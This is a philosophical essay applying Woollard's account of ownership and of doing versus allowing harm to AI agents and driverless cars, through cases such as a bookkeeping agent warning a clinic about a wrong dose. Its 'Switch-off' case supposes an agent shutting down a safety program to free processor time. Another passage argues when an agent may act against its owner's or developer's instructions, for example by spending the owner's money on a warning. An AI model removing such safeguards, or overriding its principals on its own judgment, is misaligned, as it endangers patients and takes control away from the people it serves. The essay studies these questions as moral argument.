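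Both duties have to leave people in charge of what is theirs. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Woollard looks for the greatest requirement to help that is compatible with our bodies and resources genuinely belonging to us. People can be required to make a large sacrifice if the occasion for it rarely arises. Someone who breaks an arm saving a drowning child once in her life can still plan the rest of it. But people far away always need help, and if she had to sacrifice as much each time as she did for the child, she would have little say over her own life. The contributions she is regularly required to make must therefore be modest.

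The kind of resource also matters, because Woollard gives external possessions weaker protection than bodies, and an AI agent's help nearly always uses external possessions. Suppose Dora, the nurse from the earlier examples, also owns a nursing robot that stands idle at night. She may refuse to nurse Carl for a month, because doing so would take over her body and her days. Refusing to lend him the robot is much harder to justify, because lending it would only use some electricity and cause some wear.

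So under step 4 of the argument, an AI agent may decline a task only if its owner could refuse the burden that the agent's help would place on her. That burden is often smaller than the burden of doing the task herself, because the agent spares her the effort, so the agent is not permitted to decline every task that she could decline to perform herself.

Occasionally the owner's body is at stake. Suppose an AI agent controls a man's home oxygen machine during a power cut. The battery can keep only one person alive until morning, and a neighbour also needs oxygen. The owner may refuse to die for his neighbour, just as Bob may refuse to die for Victor, so the agent may keep the machine running for the owner. The derived permission has its full strength here, but such cases rarely arise in work like bookkeeping and shopping.

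A company has no body to protect and no life to plan. If its money has the kind of protection that Woollard describes, this is presumably because the money serves people, such as shareholders and employees. A cost spread over thousands of them may restrict each person's life very little.

### Who is personally involved?

Someone who walks past the pond is personally involved in the child's emergency. In Warn, the shopkeeper may be asleep when the agent reads the clinic's record. Only the agent has come across the danger, and it owns nothing.

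If we say that nobody is personally involved, the shopkeeper owes Ana only what she owes any stranger in need. But people could then avoid the emergency duty by sending agents in their place and telling them not to report what they find.

The alternative is to treat the agent's discovery as the owner's. The law often similarly treats facts that a human agent knows as known to the principal. This rule is harder to apply to software because, as Kolt observes, it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows". A system could process thousands of records that contain warning signs without identifying any danger. In Warn, however, the agent has found the mistake and can predict the result.

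Woollard limits the emergency duty to personal involvement because such emergencies are rare enough that the duty can demand large sacrifices. This suggests also asking how rare the emergency is for each party. If the shopkeeper's agent comes upon Ana while on an errand, that is rare for the shopkeeper, whether or not she reads the record herself. It isn't rare for a developer whose systems read millions of records a day. The same danger can therefore be an emergency for the user and part of an ongoing need for the developer.

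### Two ways to count one cost

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million tasks a day, one task in 1,000 reveals a stranger at risk, and each warning costs $0.50. The service would then send 10,000 warnings a day, at a total cost of $5,000.

If the developer pays, the warnings cost it $5,000 a day, or $1.825 million a year. If each user instead pays for the warnings that arise from her own tasks, a person with three tasks a day pays about $0.55 a year, because on average about 1.1 of her 1,095 yearly tasks reveal a danger. The total is the same, but roughly 3.3 million users share it.

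| Invented example | Developer pays | A user with three tasks a day pays |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings a year | 3.65 million | About 1.1 |
| Yearly cost at $0.50 a warning | $1.825 million | About $0.55 |
| Yearly cost at $200 a warning | $730 million | About $219 |

Paying 55 cents a year clearly doesn't leave her money at the disposal of strangers. The developer's bill looks more like a standing commitment, so the relevant duty is the duty to make regular contributions. Whether $1.825 million is modest depends on the company. It is 5% of revenue for a company that takes in $36.5 million a year, and negligible for one that takes in billions.

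The bottom row of the table replaces the 50 cents with the $200 fine from Warn. The developer would then owe $730 million a year, which few companies could consider a modest contribution. The average user would pay $219 a year. If the dangers turn up at random, about a third of users would pay nothing in a given year, and about one in ten would pay for three or more warnings. For most users, a warning would still be the kind of rare emergency in which a person should accept a real loss.

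A developer therefore can't justify refusing to pay just by quoting the $730 million total. If users pay the fines, that money is not the developer's to withhold, and each user has to justify withholding only her own $200. Likewise, the fact that the developer's bill would come to only 55 cents per user doesn't show that the developer must pay it, unless the users are the ones who pay.

### When the principals disagree

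Suppose the shopkeeper wants her agent to warn the clinic, but the developer forbids its models to contact third parties. The budget and the email account are hers, so they give the developer no grounds to refuse. But the developer has a say over the servers and the weights, and it lets her use them on certain terms, as a rental firm does with a car. If the developer enforces those terms, it withholds only its own resources, and the shopkeeper can still telephone the clinic.

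She can do that only if she knows about Ana. A developer whose rule also stopped the agent from telling her would be withholding its servers and also preventing her from using her own phone and voice to help. English law has a principle about this kind of interference. According to Keoghs' *Woodcock v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire*, a law firm's summary of a case against the police, a person must take reasonable steps to help someone if he knows, or ought to know, that they need help and that he has deterred or prevented somebody else from giving it.

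The court refused to apply the principle in that case, partly because there was no direct evidence of what a neighbour would have done if the police call handler had spoken to her differently. The neighbour had said she didn't really want to get involved. The shopkeeper in this example does want to help, so the developer could not use that defence.

Even a developer that hides nothing can't always insist on its ban on contacting third parties. The ban may be as sensible as the rule that required Gardner to stay in his truck, but it may still have to give way when someone is about to die.

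In the reverse case, the developer has trained its models to warn people in serious danger, while the shopkeeper has told her agent to finish the filing whatever happens. The developer may use its own servers and money to give the warning while the filing continues. It may not spend the shopkeeper's $200 unless she accepted such warnings when she signed up or would have had to pay anyway. In Warn she would have had to pay, so her instruction doesn't protect the money. If she would lose her shop because of the warning, her refusal would have far more weight, and the developer's good intentions wouldn't entitle it to take her livelihood.

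A principal can authorize an agent to use only what belongs to that principal. The shopkeeper can't authorize her agent to enter the clinic's system without the clinic's permission, however much she wants to help, because the system isn't hers.

### Duties that owners have already accepted

A critic might reply that owners gave up some of their freedom to refuse when they chose to send an AI agent out among strangers. They also benefit from its work, so perhaps they can't treat the dangers it finds as no concern of theirs.

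The law of negligence shows what this objection can establish. Under English law, people generally have no duty to protect others from harm, with several exceptions. The UK Supreme Court case *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* concerned a man who died in a road accident after the police had attended an earlier accident on the same stretch of road. His widow argued mainly that the police had made matters worse, and alternatively that one of the exceptions applied. In another police case, summarized by the barristers' chambers Doughty Street Chambers, judges held that the police may have to protect someone from a danger they have created. They normally have no such duty when the danger came from elsewhere, unless they have done something like assuming responsibility for the person.

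An owner whose agent has corrupted Ana's record, as in Overwrite, has created the danger, so the owner can't decline to warn the clinic as if Ana were any stranger in need. A company that supplies a dose-checking agent to the clinic has taken on responsibility for catching mistakes. If that agent stays silent to save processor time, the company can't defend the silence by saying that it owns the processors.

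Two old railway cases show how a worker's duties can depend on his employer's duties and on the job he accepts. In 1869, a watchman left his post, and a train then killed a man. An English judge found the watchman not criminally liable because the railway had no statutory duty to provide a watchman, and his duty to the public was no wider than the railway's. About thirty years later, a gatekeeper went to lunch and left a level crossing open. A court convicted him because he had taken on the job of keeping the gate.

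Owners can also have duties that they never chose. *Negligence duty of care omissions*, a set of study notes, describes a landowner in the Australian bush whom a court held liable for not doing enough about a fire on his land, which lightning had started and which threatened his neighbours. The closest equivalent for the owner of an AI agent may be a virus that a stranger has planted on the owner's servers and that is spreading to other people's.

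The shopkeeper's position is different because her agent did not cause the clinic's mistake, she never took on the job of checking doses, and the danger doesn't come from anything she owns. If she has to pay for a warning, it is because she would owe Ana that even if she had no agent. Someone who releases an agent therefore takes on some specific duties, but doesn't promise to rescue everyone the agent comes across.

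Owners can take on further duties over time. Woollard considers a version of Impoverished Village in which villagers have lived for more than a year on interest from your account. She thinks that the money is still yours to withdraw, but that you may have to give them notice if they have come to rely on it. A developer whose agents had warned clinics for years might similarly owe the clinics notice before switching the warnings off, because they might have cut back their own checks.

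### The $200 fine

The derived permission fails in Warn. The developer and the operator lose almost nothing, because the shopkeeper has prepaid for the processor time. The shopkeeper loses her budget and $200, but she would have to accept that loss if she had found the error herself. If the agent can reach her in time, it should tell her, and she may find a cheaper way to alert the clinic. If it can't, it should send the warning and report what it has spent.

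The answer changes only slowly as her loss grows. Suppose filing late would cost her $20,000. The emergency duty can require substantial sacrifices, so even this loss may not justify silence if the dose could kill Ana, and it is hard to say how large a loss would end the duty. If she stood to lose her life, as Bob does, the agent would clearly be allowed to stay silent, but still not to corrupt the record in Overwrite.

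If the warning would use up the agent's remaining processor time and end its run, the loss to weigh against the danger to Ana is what the shopkeeper would have to pay to start another run.

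## How ownership of a protection decides whether removing it harms

Ownership limits what people must give up to prevent harm. On Woollard's account, it can also determine whether someone has done harm or only allowed it.

In Woollard's case Drive-Away, Bob's parked car shields Victor from a boulder, and Bob drives it away to get to the hospital. Bob merely allows Victor's death. If the car were Victor's, Bob would do the harm, even though his movements and motive would be the same. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, adds that if Bob has been bitten by a snake, he may take his own car to save his life, even while Victor is using it as a shield, but he may not take Victor's.

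A missing barrier is normally a background condition. But if the barrier belonged to the victim, its absence is part of the sequence leading to his death, because he has lost protection he had provided for himself. The same is true when someone removes a skydiver's parachute before the jump.

### McMahan's test and Woollard's revision

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan looked for empirical criteria to tell when removing life-supporting aid or protection is killing and when it is letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that someone who removes a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if he provided the barrier and it either still needs something from him or has not started to work, and otherwise he does the harm.

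In one of McMahan's cases, a man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter sets up a self-standing net beneath him. The man's enemy pulls the net away, and the man dies. The enemy has killed him, because the enemy had not provided the net. If the firefighter instead moves the net to catch five other people, he only lets the man die, because he provided the net and it had not yet caught anyone.

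The test also handles Impoverished Village, because the money you stop your accountant from giving has not yet reached the villagers. It has more trouble with the version in which they already live on interest from your account, since that aid is working and needs no further action from you. Woollard thinks you still merely allow harm if you withdraw the money. She concludes that the decisive question is whether the barrier requires the continued use of resources that belong to the agent.

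She also supports this revision by arguing that if owning the money is enough to make you the provider, even though the accountant arranged everything, it should be enough to make the continued use of your money a continuing contribution.

McMahan had already given ownership some role. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) quotes a passage in which he counts aid as still depending on its provider whenever it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider", even if the provider has nothing more to do. A life-support machine may run by itself, but it still uses its owner's resources, which he can't then use for something else.

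### Is the classification circular?

*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* argues that this reliance on ownership is circular. Defenders of the asymmetry say that withdrawing aid is sometimes permissible because it only lets someone die, so they can't also say that it counts as letting die because the remover had a right to withdraw the aid. The article instead proposes a morally neutral test, on which you let something happen only if events go as they would have gone had you made no decision. Under this test, anyone who disconnects a working life-support machine causes the patient's death, whoever owns the machine.

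Woollard agrees that her classification depends on a moral fact, and thinks it should. For her, doing harm is a way of intruding on another person, and nobody can tell whether Bob has intruded on Victor without knowing what belongs to Victor. Her account is also less circular than the objection suggests, because Bob's owning the car does not settle whether he may move it. If he drove it away to buy an ice cream, he would only be allowing Victor's death, but he would still be acting very wrongly.

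Some philosophers avoid the problem by treating every removal of a barrier the same way. Quinn and Bennett classify it as doing harm, and Samuel Rickless classifies it as allowing harm. Each side then has to explain away some of the examples. Rickless, for instance, thinks the enemy's malice distorts people's judgment about the net.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland instead put removals in a separate category, *enabling harm*. The agent acts, but no complete causal process, such as a transfer of energy, connects the action to the victim. They cite experiments in which people disagreed about whether removing a barrier was doing harm. People were more inclined to call it doing harm if the agent knew what would happen and could easily have refrained. Woollard replies that a sequence can be unbroken without any straightforward transfer of energy, as when someone donates money through internet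 banking. Her reply is especially relevant to AI agents, which often act only by sending messages and commands.

Ownership of a barrier may matter even to philosophers who reject Woollard's classification. Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as a separate category, but thinks it is worse than allowing harm only when the resources the victim needs do not belong to the agent. Timothy Hall thinks the moral status of denying someone a resource depends largely on who has a right to it.

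### The fuller rule

Many barriers belong neither to the person who removes them nor to the person they protect. Woollard's book has a rule for these, which Blair reports. Removing a barrier is doing harm if at least one of the following is true:

- The barrier belongs to the victim.
- It belongs to a third party who has legitimately authorised it to protect the victim.
- The victim has a claim to it that does not rest on need.

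The last condition has to exclude need. Victor desperately needs Bob's car, and if that need gave him a claim to it, Bob would do harm by driving away in his own car.

Woollard's 2013 paper treats an unclaimed natural object as the victim's only while he is obviously using it, and otherwise as the agent's. Removing a rock that nobody is sheltering behind therefore merely allows harm.

### Switching off a safeguard

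Another version of the clinic case, *Switch-off*, applies this rule to an AI agent. Somebody at the clinic has mistakenly ordered a dangerous dose for Ana, but a program is holding the order back. The program shares a server with the shopkeeper's bookkeeping agent, which needs the processor time to file her taxes before the deadline. The agent knows that the program is holding back the order but switches it off anyway. The order goes through, and Ana gets the dose.

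The program could belong to any of several parties:

- **The shopkeeper.** She has lent it to the clinic to protect patients and pays for its processor time. In relation to the agent, she is a third party who has authorised the protection, so an agent that switches it off without being asked does harm.
- **The clinic.** The program is its own safety check. The clinic has authorised it to protect patients, so the agent does harm. Ana may also have a claim to the check as part of the treatment she is paying for. If so, even the clinic could not switch it off and describe this as merely withdrawing its own aid.
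- **A third company.** It offers the program to local clinics as protection for their patients, and the agent again does harm.
- **Nobody.** The program is left over from a firm that no longer exists, and it is blocking the order by accident. Nobody meant it to protect Ana, and she has no claim to it, so the agent merely allows harm.

The results also depend on whether the agent acts unasked or carries out a decision by the shopkeeper to switch the program off:

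| Whose program blocks the order | The agent acts unasked | The shopkeeper has decided to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper's, lent as protection | Does harm | Allows harm |
| The clinic's | Does harm | Does harm |
| A third company's, offered as protection | Does harm | Does harm |
| Nobody's, blocking by accident | Allows harm | Allows harm |

Woollard wrote her rule for people, and the claims here about AI are inferences from it. When Bob takes his car, he merely allows Victor's death, because he owns the car. An AI that owns nothing can never rely on ownership in this way. When it removes a barrier that someone has legitimately put up to protect a person, it does harm unless it is acting for the barrier's owner.

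Even when the agent only allows harm, it has no permission of its own to do so. The only reason to stop the ownerless program is to spare the shopkeeper a $200 fine, so the agent should leave it running and file late.

The same command could stop the program in every row of the table, so a developer can't implement the constraint against doing harm just by listing forbidden commands. The agent would have to find out who set the program up and what it was for. If it can't, it seems safer to assume that somebody is relying on the program.

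### Where the rule is silent

We can apply Woollard's rule only if we know who owns the barrier. A running program combines code, processor time and an account, and each may belong to someone different. If the ownerless program occupies processor time that the shopkeeper has rented, perhaps it blocks the order with her resources after all. The rule does not specify which component determines who owns the barrier.

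It is also unclear whether removing a protection does harm when the victim is using a third party's property without the owner's knowledge. Suppose Victor shelters behind a stranger's car. In her paper, Woollard counts a third party's property as the victim's if its owner intends him to use it, and as the agent's if the owner doesn't and the victim isn't using it. Neither condition is met here, because Victor is using the car but the stranger doesn't intend him to. The rule in her book seems to imply that if Bob drove the car away, he would be stealing from the stranger but merely allowing Victor's death. Similarly, a clinic might come to rely on a stranger's program that blocks bad orders by accident. Reliance may give the clinic's patients a claim that does not rest on need, but Blair's summary does not specify what creates such claims.

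The rule is also unclear about what "legitimately" requires. A company that ran its safety check on processor time stolen from the shopkeeper could hardly authorise anyone to rely on it. If she took the time back, she would be withdrawing her own resources. But the rule leaves open how serious a defect in the company's title must be before its authorisation stops counting.

A person can be a barrier too. In the Tindall case, as Doughty Street Chambers summarise it, the claimant alleged that the police had made matters worse by causing a motorist to stop warning other drivers about black ice. The courts rejected the claim. The English principle about keeping help away covers only people who knew, or ought to have known, that they were doing so, but Woollard's classification does not require such knowledge. If Bob drove off in Victor's car without noticing Victor, he would still do harm, though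 he might not be to blame.

### Acting on the shopkeeper's instructions

If the shopkeeper owns the program, her decision to withdraw it changes the agent's act from doing harm to allowing it. McMahan's account supports this, because he thinks one person can remove a barrier on another's behalf. If a patient survives only because he is connected to someone else's body, and a doctor disconnects them at that person's request, the doctor may merely let the patient die. Likewise, when the shopkeeper tells her agent to shut down her program, the agent removes the barrier on her behalf.

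*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* denies that authorisation can affect whether removing a protection harms, because the remover does the same thing whoever authorised it. The objection has some force for software, since one added line of instructions would turn killing into letting die. But permission often changes what an act is without changing the movements involved. For example, a porter who takes a guest's umbrella is stealing it, unless the guest has asked him to fetch it.

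However, the shopkeeper's decision has to be about the program. If she has only told the agent to finish the filing whatever it takes, she hasn't decided to withdraw protection from patients. She may not know that anyone is in danger, and she probably wouldn't want a stranger poisoned to save her $200. So an agent that stops the program because of that instruction is still doing something she didn't ask for, and it does harm.

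She can also decide only about what she owns. She can't authorise the agent to switch off the clinic's program or the third company's, just as Bob's friend can't authorise him to take Victor's car. If the agent does so on her orders, it removes someone else's barrier, and she shares responsibility for the harm.

Owning the program also isn't enough to make it right for her to withdraw it. She would be obliged to accept a $200 fine to warn the clinic, so she can't justify withdrawing the protection to avoid the same fine.

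The company that rents out the server may have even less freedom than the shopkeeper. Rented processor time, like a rented car, presumably belongs to the shopkeeper until the rental ends. If the company cut her program off early to free the processors for another customer, it would remove a third party's protection and do harm. Declining to renew the rental would withdraw only the company's own resources.

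### When the danger comes from one's own property

Under Woollard's amendment for guns, removing one's own barrier is doing harm if the barrier is also part of the threat, like the catch that Bob releases by pulling the trigger. Woollard applies the same amendment to normative imposition. A rule that forbids Bob to release the catch does not impose on him, because the catch protects Victor only from Bob's own gun, and leaving it alone gives Victor nothing that Bob was entitled to withhold. A duty to drive his car into the boulder's path would impose on Bob, since it would make the car available to protect Victor from a danger unrelated to Bob's property.

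Woollard's amendment also seems to solve a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises for McMahan. An innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and an executioner who owns the trapdoor opens it. McMahan's test may imply that the executioner only withdraws his own support from the man. But the trapdoor is part of the device that hangs the man, so under the amendment the executioner kills him.

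Her claim is about someone who would release a danger, whereas an owner whose AI is already causing harm would have to act to stop it. Suppose the shopkeeper discovers that her agent is corrupting one dose after another in the clinic's records, and she can stop it with a command. A duty to give that command would require her to use her resources in a specific way for the patients' sake, which fits Woollard's original definition of normative imposition.

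But the reasoning about the gun seems to cover this case too. When the shopkeeper stops her agent, she only keeps it from intruding on the patients and doesn't give them any use of it. If Bob's handbrake failed and his car began to roll towards Victor, Bob could not refuse to press the brake pedal on the ground that the car was his. Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, reports Woollard's related suggestion that a duty to aid seems to demand less of a person who is herself part of the threat. Woollard was writing about a person's own body and conduct, so applying the point to someone's software is an inference.

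If the inference is sound, the agent's owner has much less room to use her own losses as an excuse. It was hard to say how large a loss would excuse the shopkeeper from warning the clinic about its own mistake, which endangered Ana. But if her agent is the source of the danger, she has to stop it even if she loses $20,000. The oxygen machine is a harder case. Its owner may keep his own battery during a power cut, even though his neighbour also needs oxygen. But if his AI agent has started draining the neighbour's battery to keep him alive, the reasoning about the gun implies that he has to make it stop, even though he will die.

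Several parties may own part of the sequence, since the developer's weights and servers, the operator's software and the shopkeeper's account can all contribute to the corrupted records. Each party has a duty to shut off its own part if it knows about the harm and the others have not acted, because doing so would not count as aid to a stranger. But if another customer on the same server could stop the agent only by sacrificing his own work, he would be giving aid, and the ordinary limits on the duty to aid would apply.

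### Harm already set in motion

Stopping the agent may not be enough. If it has already changed Ana's record, a nurse will give her the wrong dose that afternoon unless someone warns the clinic. Philosophers use the term *letting oneself do harm* for failing to prevent a harm one has already set in motion, and it is not clearly a case of either harming or allowing harm.

Unruh discusses a case called Poisoner, in which Agent poisons a teapot in the morning. Victim drinks from it every afternoon and will die unless Agent warns him. Suppose she can either warn him or save two strangers from drowning. Most people think she should warn Victim, so letting him die seems worse than merely allowing a death. But suppose instead that two people will drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by running over someone trapped on the road. Most people think she may not run that person over, so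 letting her victims die seems less bad than killing someone now.

Unruh concludes that letting oneself do harm is an unusual form of allowing harm, and is harder to justify than the ordinary kind. She explains this by arguing that people have special obligations to those they have wronged. These obligations give their victims priority over strangers but are not strong enough to permit killing. She extends them to people one can foresee wronging. Someone who tends to drive drunk should book a taxi before the evening starts, even if donating the fare could save a life. By the same reasoning, a company that expects its AI agent to corrupt records should pay for safeguards before starting it, even if donating the money would do more good.

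Ingmar Persson sees "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of rights than about everyone else's. Special obligations partly answer this objection, because they direct the agent's concern towards the people she has endangered rather than her own record. But they don't resolve every case. Unruh takes one of the hardest from Jason Hanna, and it adapts naturally to software. A company's update has corrupted the dose records of five patients. The company runs a repair that restores those records but corrupts Ana's. It can still roll the repair back, which would make Ana safe but endanger the five again.

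Hanna would presumably say that the company should roll back the repair, since it should never have saved the five by endangering Ana. Unruh replies that the five are now safe and that perhaps nobody may endanger them again, but she does not decide between these views. For the same reason, it is unclear whether a company may delete its backups in advance so that nobody can reverse the repair.

Letting oneself do harm also requires the same agent to persist from the original act to the later failure to prevent the harm. Unruh thinks institutions can persist in this way. A city council that bought faulty railway switches and never replaces them lets itself do harm, whereas a pressure group that fails to complain merely allows it. A company can also persist in this way, but it is less clear that an AI agent does. The run that changed Ana's record in the morning may share only its weights with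 the run that could warn the clinic in the afternoon. The special obligation is therefore easier to assign to whoever deployed the agent, provided the agent's act counts as the deployer's own.

Past conduct and present ownership can make different people responsible. Suppose a company deploys an agent that corrupts Ana's record, and the company sells the whole service while the agent is still running. The company owes Ana a warning because it endangered her, even though it no longer owns the agent. The buyer has not wronged anyone yet, but it now owns the agent and is responsible for stopping it.

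## Driverless cars as a test of the ownership account

Most of the claims about AI so far have been inferences from what Woollard wrote about people, but in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023) she applies her account to a machine herself, the driverless car. The title refers to a family of thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A driverless car is a useful test of the ownership account because, unlike a bookkeeping agent, it is a physical object that can crush one person while carrying another.

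### What changes when nobody is driving

In an ordinary trolley case, the outcome depends directly on what a human does. A driverless car itself brakes or swerves, although people designed it, bought it and sent it out. On what Woollard calls the traditional view, the car is not a moral agent. She argues that even with a perfect theory of what drivers should do, we would not know what driverless cars should do.

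How much of the theory applies to driverless cars depends on what justifies the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm. Quinn's defence rests on the victim's rights, so it requires only a victim who has them. Scheffler's rests on the agent's responsibility for its own conduct, so it requires a suitable agent. Woollard's requires both, because it guards against causal and normative imposition. A driverless car may have nothing of its own to protect, unlike the people it might hit, who have their bodies. Woollard therefore examines the constraint against doing harm separately from the permission to allow it.

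### Two journeys to hospital

In Hospital Trolley, a trolley is taking an injured passenger to hospital, and an innocent person is trapped on the track ahead. If the driver stops, the passenger will die because of the delay. If he doesn't, the trolley will crush the person on the track. Hospital Driverless Car replaces the trolley with a driverless car on a road too narrow to swerve on, and the trapped person with a pedestrian. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, a short summary of her article, Woollard credits Frances Kamm with an earlier version of the car case.

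Woollard thinks both vehicles must stop. One person dies either way, so a rule that only counted deaths would give no reason to prefer stopping. In her view, the simplest explanation is that driving on would do harm to the person in the road, and that a constraint protects that person.

Ownership partly explains this case. The pedestrian's body belongs to her, whatever is about to run her over. The passenger's body belongs to him too, but stopping the car does not intrude on it. If the car stops, he loses its help and dies of injuries he already had. It would make no difference if he owned the car, just as owning a car does not entitle Bob to drive it over Victor.

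But the pedestrian's authority over her body can't be the whole explanation, because lightning can strike her without infringing anybody's rights. To explain how the driverless car differs from lightning, Woollard appeals to agency rather than belonging.

### Doing harm through a machine

The philosophers Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, whose view Woollard discusses, place autonomous machines closer to natural disasters than to human agents. They argue that an agent must act for reasons, that acting for reasons requires beliefs or desires, and that these require consciousness, which machines lack at least for now. If they are right, we can judge what a machine does only by its results. But they do not conclude that people may build whatever machine has the best results. Designing a machine that will kill a woman called Agatha seems hardly less wrong than killing her yourself.

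Agatha's killer programs the machine deliberately, whereas most programmers would at worst fail to prevent a collision. Woollard takes from Quinn the idea that someone can do harm through an object without moving. In Quinn's case Rescue III, an agent is on a train, on the way to save five people, and there is a person on the track ahead. The agent could stop the train by pulling a cord, but the five would die because of the delay. Quinn held that an agent who doesn't pull the cord violates the constraint against doing harm, because he controls the train and intends it to continue.

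Woollard keeps the idea but rejects the test. If a log is rolling towards your enemy and you choose not to block it with a stone because you want him hurt, you only allow the harm, despite having control and a bad intention. A driver who is too frightened to swerve when her car skids towards a pedestrian does harm, even though she has no such intention. Woollard attributes this to our identifying drivers so closely with their cars that we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body.

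Nobody has quite this relationship to a driverless car. The owner may be asleep at home, and the programmer may have left the company. Woollard thinks that our existing concepts may not determine who, if anyone, does what the car does, and that society may need a convention. The convention could identify the car with some human agent or treat the car as an agent even if it isn't one. She argues that the constraint really applies once people adopt such a practice, and that our treatment of ordinary drivers may already rest partly on convention.

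Other philosophers would rely less on a convention. Christian List compares machines to corporations and argues that a driverless car could have beliefs and might one day make moral judgments, in which case the constraint would apply to it directly. Sven Nyholm thinks that a machine people can still adjust and switch off acts as a supervised partner, and that we can hold its supervisors responsible.

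Belonging limits which conventions make sense. A right not to be struck by lightning would either be meaningless or require other people to shield you, which would extend your authority to their bodies and belongings. A right that driverless cars not run you over has neither problem. So the ownership account allows the constraint to cover driverless cars, but it doesn't by itself show that they are agents or that someone acts through them. Woollard's conclusion is therefore more cautious than the earlier inference that the constraint applies to an AI agent as much as to a clerk.

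### An empty car

Woollard starts discussing the permission to allow harm with a case from the philosopher Geoff Keeling. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians on the pavement. A driverless car can either brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which will kill him but save them. Keeling says the car is permitted to brake, because requiring it to intervene would be too demanding.

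Woollard assumes that the car is empty and asks for whom the requirement would be too demanding. The motorcyclist could object to being killed, but that is a different complaint, and Woollard sets it aside by supposing that intervening would be permissible.

Making a driverless car take part in a rescue does not wrong it, since its body does not seem to belong to it as a person's does. Woollard finds highly plausible List's view that a machine without consciousness can have rights only if those rights benefit beings who matter in themselves, and she doesn't see how a car's right to stay out of a rescue would benefit them. Her argument supports, at least for cars, the premise that nothing belongs to an AI, without comparing weights or processors to a body.

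The programmers can't usually complain either. They already have to program some response to an emergency, and making the car intervene needn't take more work than making it brake. Woollard allows for exceptions where intervention might be much harder to program without causing unwanted behaviour elsewhere, or where the law might hold the programmer, owner or user responsible for an unjust killing. Without such problems, she thinks regulators could reasonably require driverless cars to minimise traffic deaths whenever possible. She is discussing what regulators may demand when intervening is already permissible, so this wouldn't allow a car to run over one pedestrian to save two.

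The owner's claim is easier to see when the driverless car is empty. Suppose a boulder is again rolling towards Victor, and the car could stop it but would be wrecked. The owner would lose only property, which has weaker protection than a body. Woollard adds that property's protection depends more than the body's on a society's conventions about what people may own and on what terms. For example, a government might allow driverless cars on the road only if they block boulders when empty. In this case, the car's belonging to the owner explains both why the owner has a claim and why that claim is too weak to justify letting Victor die.

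### A passenger inside

Now suppose the car has a passenger, who would probably die if it blocked the boulder. Most people would think it too demanding to make her sacrifice herself, but Woollard points out that she doesn't have to do anything. A duty to drive into the boulder's path would require Bob to use his body for Victor's benefit, whereas the driverless car moves by itself and takes the passenger with it.

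The passenger therefore needs protection from a kind of causal imposition, since the car would carry her body into danger. The driver's permission to allow harm becomes a constraint against harming the passenger. Bob may choose to give up his life to save Victor, but a car that made the same manoeuvre with an unwilling passenger would wrong her.

Woollard does not say how strong the passenger's protection is. She compares the case to one in which someone stops a trolley by pushing a large metal sphere off a bridge with a person inside. The sphere's weight stops the trolley, and the person is merely carried along. Judging this case requires knowing whether it matters that the rescuer uses the sphere and not the person. A similar question underlies the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intended harm is harder to justify than harm one only foresees. Woollard concludes that a version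 of the asymmetry for driverless cars may have to include elements of this doctrine, which belonging alone does not supply.

### Private cars and robotaxis

Woollard notes that passengers may or may not own the car, but she does not develop the difference, so the comparison below is an inference from her premises. Suppose Priya is riding in her own driverless car, while Leo is riding in a driverless taxi he has hired from the company that owns it.

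| Whose resources | Priya's car | Leo's robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger's | Her body and her car | His body and a seat for one journey |
| The car owner's | Priya is the owner | The company's car and money |
| The manufacturer's | Money, if it is liable for faults | The same, and the car too if it runs the fleet |
| The pedestrian's | Her body | Her body |

Leo owns his body just as Priya owns hers, so neither car may carry its passenger into the boulder's path without that passenger's consent. The company can offer its car for a rescue, but only Leo can offer himself. Priya can offer both her car and herself, but not a friend in the back seat.

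A rented car can belong to its driver in Woollard's sense, but Leo can only choose the robotaxi's destination, and the company keeps control of the vehicle. If the robotaxi stops to shield a stranger, the company bears the damage to the car and Leo loses only time, which is a weak reason to let the stranger die.

Who owns the car matters more when the car itself is the danger. Suppose its brakes fail and it will hit a pedestrian unless it steers into a wall, which would kill the passenger. If an owner must stop her own machine from harming people even when doing so would seriously harm her, Priya has little ground to object to her car steering into the wall. That duty wouldn't apply to Leo, because he doesn't own the car.

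Antti Kauppinen, whose argument Woollard discusses, would treat Leo more like Priya, because Leo ordered his journey just as she did. Kauppinen holds that users of driverless cars are responsible for creating a risky situation, so the cars should shift risk from innocent outsiders to users. Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters, but thinks it may also matter whether the person would count as killing the bystander. Under a convention that identified a robotaxi with the company running it, Leo would not be the killer. The company would do harm whichever way the car went, so the asymmetry between harming and allowing harm would not determine where the car should steer.

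### A machine without duties

Some philosophers doubt that principles written for people fit driverless cars at all. A pedestrian's right not to be run over normally corresponds to other people's duty not to run her over. If the car has no duties, and no human being has breached one, it is hard to explain how a collision could violate her right.

A pedestrian hit by a driverless car seems to have a better claim to redress than someone struck by lightning, whose injury is just bad luck. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *The Realm of Rights* that something can violate rights without being a moral agent. Jeff McMahan objected that no moral constraint can apply to a falling boulder or a charging tiger, so neither can violate a right. Designers could make a car behave as though it had duties. This might protect pedestrians as well as real duties would, though the car would not understand that they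 have rights.

Woollard's proposal avoids the difficulty by using a convention to determine whose conduct counts, but until such a convention exists, it is unclear who has wronged the pedestrian.

A related worry is that delegating an act to a machine might make it permissible. If pushing a man off a bridge is wrong partly because of the pusher's attitude towards him, that part of the wrong disappears when a robot pushes him. This is less of a problem for the ownership account than for accounts centred on the agent, because the man owns his body no matter who or what pushes him.

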